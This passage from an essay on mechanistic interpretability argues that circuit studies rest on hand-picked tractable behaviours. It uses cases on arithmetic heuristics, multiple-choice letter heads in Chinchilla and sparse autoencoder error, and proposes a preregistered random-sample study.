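Some phenomena from the indirect object identification circuit also turned up elsewhere. Other researchers found that later layers compensate for an ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model, and that one of the heads that lowered the correct name's score suppresses copying in ordinary web text. Biologists can generalise from fruit flies because species share ancestors. Transformers share a common architecture and training data, which similarly gives a reason to expect the same mechanisms in different models. But it gives much less reason to expect that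 two behaviours of one model, such as choosing between two names and summarising a contract, work alike.

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites the recurrence of circuits such as induction heads across models and scales as a sign that these circuits are stable algorithms rather than incidental patterns. The evidence for this is good, but the argument has the same limit as the first. A mechanism could occur in every language model and still account for only a small part of what each one does.

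If a model uses the same attention heads for many tasks, explaining how it does one task partly explains how it does the others. Merullo and colleagues found that indirect object identification and a task about coloured objects shared most of their important heads. Makou and colleagues cite several other studies that found shared components in related tasks.

However, overlap between circuits can be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines circuits for single examples in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to that task. If each task's circuit has 40 components, and the same 30 are needed for every task, any two circuits will share at least 30 components even if the parts that distinguish the tasks have nothing in common.

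Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task, since removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's. But only a small fraction of the neurons in each example's circuit recurred across examples of the same task. Researchers can therefore find a circuit that is stable or one that is task-specific, depending on the size of the parts they study, but these results give little evidence of a circuit that is both. Merullo and colleagues' result is more convincing than overlap alone because they changed what the shared heads attended to, and the model's answers improved as expected from the name circuit.

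### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models use a much less orderly method for arithmetic than the short algorithm children learn for adding numbers, even though having such an algorithm makes arithmetic look like an ideal candidate for a tidy circuit.

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of them fine-tuned for arithmetic. The prompts were short sums such as "226 − 68 =", using all four basic operations. Every number was a single token, which limited the numbers in Llama 3 prompts to the range from 0 to 1,000. For each operation, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

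They first patched whole attention heads and MLPs. In Llama-3-8B, a few heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produced the answer. With everything else mean-ablated, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. This score is lenient because it measures the right answer's logit as a share of the highest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, the circuit gives the wrong answer but still scores 0.96.

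Stopping here would give a simple diagram much like those in the famous cases, but it would not explain how the MLPs calculate anything. Nikankin and colleagues looked inside the MLPs and found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, or when it fell within a certain range.

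The contributions of many neurons add up to produce the answer, and no single neuron determines it. As a simplified example, suppose one group of neurons adds 1 to the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The logit of 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, rises by 3, and no other number's logit rises by more than 2. If a researcher removes the third group, 158 ties with 168 and 178.

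To test whether such rules account for the important neurons in general, Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that compared each neuron's activity with a list of rule types. The program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type. They then set all the neurons of one type to zero. On prompts where the rule applied, average accuracy fell by 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on prompts where it did not apply. When they instead removed neurons for several of the rules that applied to a given prompt, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

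The rules formed gradually during Pythia's training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues call the result a "bag of heuristics". When they tested why the model sometimes fails, they found that more rules applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right, but those rules gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

This evidence has its own selection problem, because Nikankin and colleagues devised the rule types after looking at the neurons. The 91% therefore partly measures how well people can recognise patterns they have already seen. A match also required only 60% overlap between a neuron's activity and the rule. The models treated numbers such as 226 as single tokens, and a model that processes one digit at a time might do something closer to the school method. Still, the ablations show that removing the neurons matched to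 a rule makes the model worse at the problems where that rule should matter.

Arithmetic remains comprehensible despite this finding. Haiku's two routes for adding 36 and 59, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size, are also partial rules that combine to give an answer. But an explanation made up of thousands of small contributions is harder to check than the three steps of the name task, and a researcher may never be able to say that it is complete.

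Other behaviours also seem to work by addition. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms of different kinds that add up to favour the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in Haiku on almost every prompt they investigated. If this is typical, researchers who look for one main path will often find a real path that produces only part of the behaviour.

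### Picking a letter in a larger model

The studies of GPT-2 small left open whether the same techniques would work on a much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied those techniques to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how the model, once it has worked out the right answer to a multiple-choice question, finds and outputs the letter next to that answer (A, B, C or D).

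Giving the letter of the right answer is a separate skill from knowing the answer. On a standard set of multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, barely better than guessing, and 32% when it was scored on the text of the answers. The large model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. To make the circuit easier to find, Lieberum and colleagues used only six topics on which Chinchilla did especially well.

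The techniques worked, identifying 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the correct letter. Patching all 45 recovered most of the model's performance. The most interesting group, the "correct letter" heads, attended to the letter of the correct answer and raised its logit.

Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information these heads use to find the letter. They split each query q and key k into its average over many prompts (μ) and the part specific to the prompt (δ), so that the attention score becomes

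q · k = q_μ · k_μ + q_δ · k_μ + q_μ · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ

Only the last term contained much information about which letter was right. The researchers could reduce the prompt-specific parts to three dimensions without harming the heads' performance. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, the simplest way to keep four points equally far apart.

If the three dimensions represent a general idea such as "the second item in a list", the heads should work with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introduction to the question made no significant difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

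The random letters are the better test, because Chinchilla did badly with numbered answers anyway. The results with random letters suggest that the heads combine a general feature for position in a list with something specific to the usual letters. The name "correct letter head" therefore describes well what these heads do on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but only partly explains how they do it. Lieberum and colleagues had chosen a task with a simple algorithm and topics on which the model was reliable. The explanation was incomplete even under these favourable conditions, so less convenient behaviours are unlikely to be easier to explain.

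### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers who work with features can study only those their tools recover, which is another kind of selection. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error gives a rough idea of how much is missing. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that, excluding a few tokens with extremely large activations, its autoencoders recover more than 70% of the squared size of the activations at every layer and more than 80% at most layers.

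Those few tokens can make the figures look much better than they are. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which most of the variation in activations, up to 99.9%, lies along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this one direction well gets an excellent score, whatever it does with the rest. If w₁ is the direction's share of the variance, then approximately

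unexplained share outside the direction = total unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

Suppose the main direction accounts for 99% of the variance and the autoencoder leaves 0.3% of the total unexplained. Nearly all of that error falls in the remaining 1%, so the autoencoder fails to explain about 30% of the variance outside the main direction. Delisle and Tan found a larger gap in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models, that unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

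*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) gives reasons to think that the part of a model's activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct is not just noise, which would hardly matter. The paper examines published autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In most layers, a linear formula based on the original activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error. Larger autoencoders also mostly did poorly on the same passages of text as smaller ones.

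Part of an autoencoder's reconstruction error seems to come from features that a larger autoencoder would learn. Another part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew. Leaving out this second part worsened the model's predictions about as much as the size of the error would suggest.

The recovered features are not a random sample of what a layer represents. When they leave 20% of the variance unexplained, the share of behaviours that researchers fail to explain may be higher or lower than 20%, because a behaviour may depend entirely on recovered features or mostly on missing ones. Researchers are more likely to publish a graph when the features they need are present, so published graphs probably understate the importance of the missing features.

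### Counting the failures

Selection can change a success rate a lot. Suppose a model has 200 behaviours of interest, and researchers try to explain the 40 that look tractable to them. They find satisfying explanations for ten and publish them, and nine of the ten hold up in later tests.

| Cases counted | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published explanations | 9 | 10 | 90% |
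| All attempts | 9 | 40 | 22.5% |
| All behaviours, if none of the other 160 could be explained | 9 | 200 | 4.5% |

Someone who reads only the published papers would see a method that works nine times in ten. Its success rate across all behaviours depends on the 160 that nobody tried. The rate is 22.5% if those are as easy as the 40 that researchers did try, and closer to 4.5% if researchers are good at spotting tractable cases.

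Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which resembles the middle row. This figure is unusually informative because few researchers publish one like it. But it relies on their own judgment rather than a fixed test, and they chose the prompts themselves.

A few studies have avoided the problem by testing every member of a group or reporting a rate for many components. Birardi and Paulo's swaps worked far more often for American states than for painters, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules accounted for a much larger share of the weights in a weight-sparse model than in ordinary ones. These rates measure different things, but both studies counted failures, and their results vary far more than successful examples alone would suggest.

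### A study that could decide the matter

A direct test would be to pick random positions in a large body of ordinary text and try to explain the model's prediction at each one. Many of these predictions would be trivial, such as "of" after "because", so researchers could first group the positions, for example by how much the prediction depends on distant words, and draw the same number from each group. They should include predictions that the model gets wrong, since circuits that reproduce its correct answers well can fail to reproduce its mistakes.

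A single prediction is not enough to establish a behaviour, so the researchers would also need to test each explanation on similar prompts. The usual methods do not check whether such prompts share a mechanism, but Rai and colleagues propose a grouping method that could.

Before looking at any results, the researchers would have to fix their criteria, including the type of ablation, the score a circuit must reach, the time allowed for each case and the new prompts on which the explanation's predictions must hold. Someone who had not worked on the explanation should choose those prompts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for such commitments in another field where experiments are cheap and researchers can quietly repeat them until one works. It allows exploration as long as researchers label it. It also lets them register several models and settings in advance,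 with a rule for combining the results. This would suit circuits because their scores depend so much on the method.

The researchers should count every failure and record whether they found no small circuit, found one that nobody could interpret, or interpreted one but then made wrong predictions. An explanation made of many partial rules, as in arithmetic, should have its own category, because it would be a different kind of success from the indirect object identification circuit.

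The sample doesn't need to be huge. If researchers explained 25 of 100 random behaviours, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 17% to 34%. If they explained 5 of 20, it would be about 11% to 47%. Gao and colleagues needed one day per circuit in their sparse models. At that rate, 100 cases would take 100 working days, though cases in ordinary models would probably take longer.

Some work from 2026 supplies parts of this design. "How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?" measures whether circuits are consistent and specific instead of assuming they are. *MechRL* trains a program to find circuits for twelve behaviours, then applies it to new ones without a separate search for each. This could make a large sample practical, although the program does not explain the circuits it finds. The open-ended questions in "The Story is Not the Science" go beyond the usual solved cases. All of these studies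 still begin with tasks that someone chose.

The random sample would be most informative if the same researchers also studied a second group of behaviours, chosen because they looked tractable, with the same time limits and tests. If they explained 80% of the chosen behaviours and 75% of the random ones, the famous cases would be a fair guide to the rest of the network. If they explained only 25% of the random ones, most of the apparent success would come from the choice of cases.
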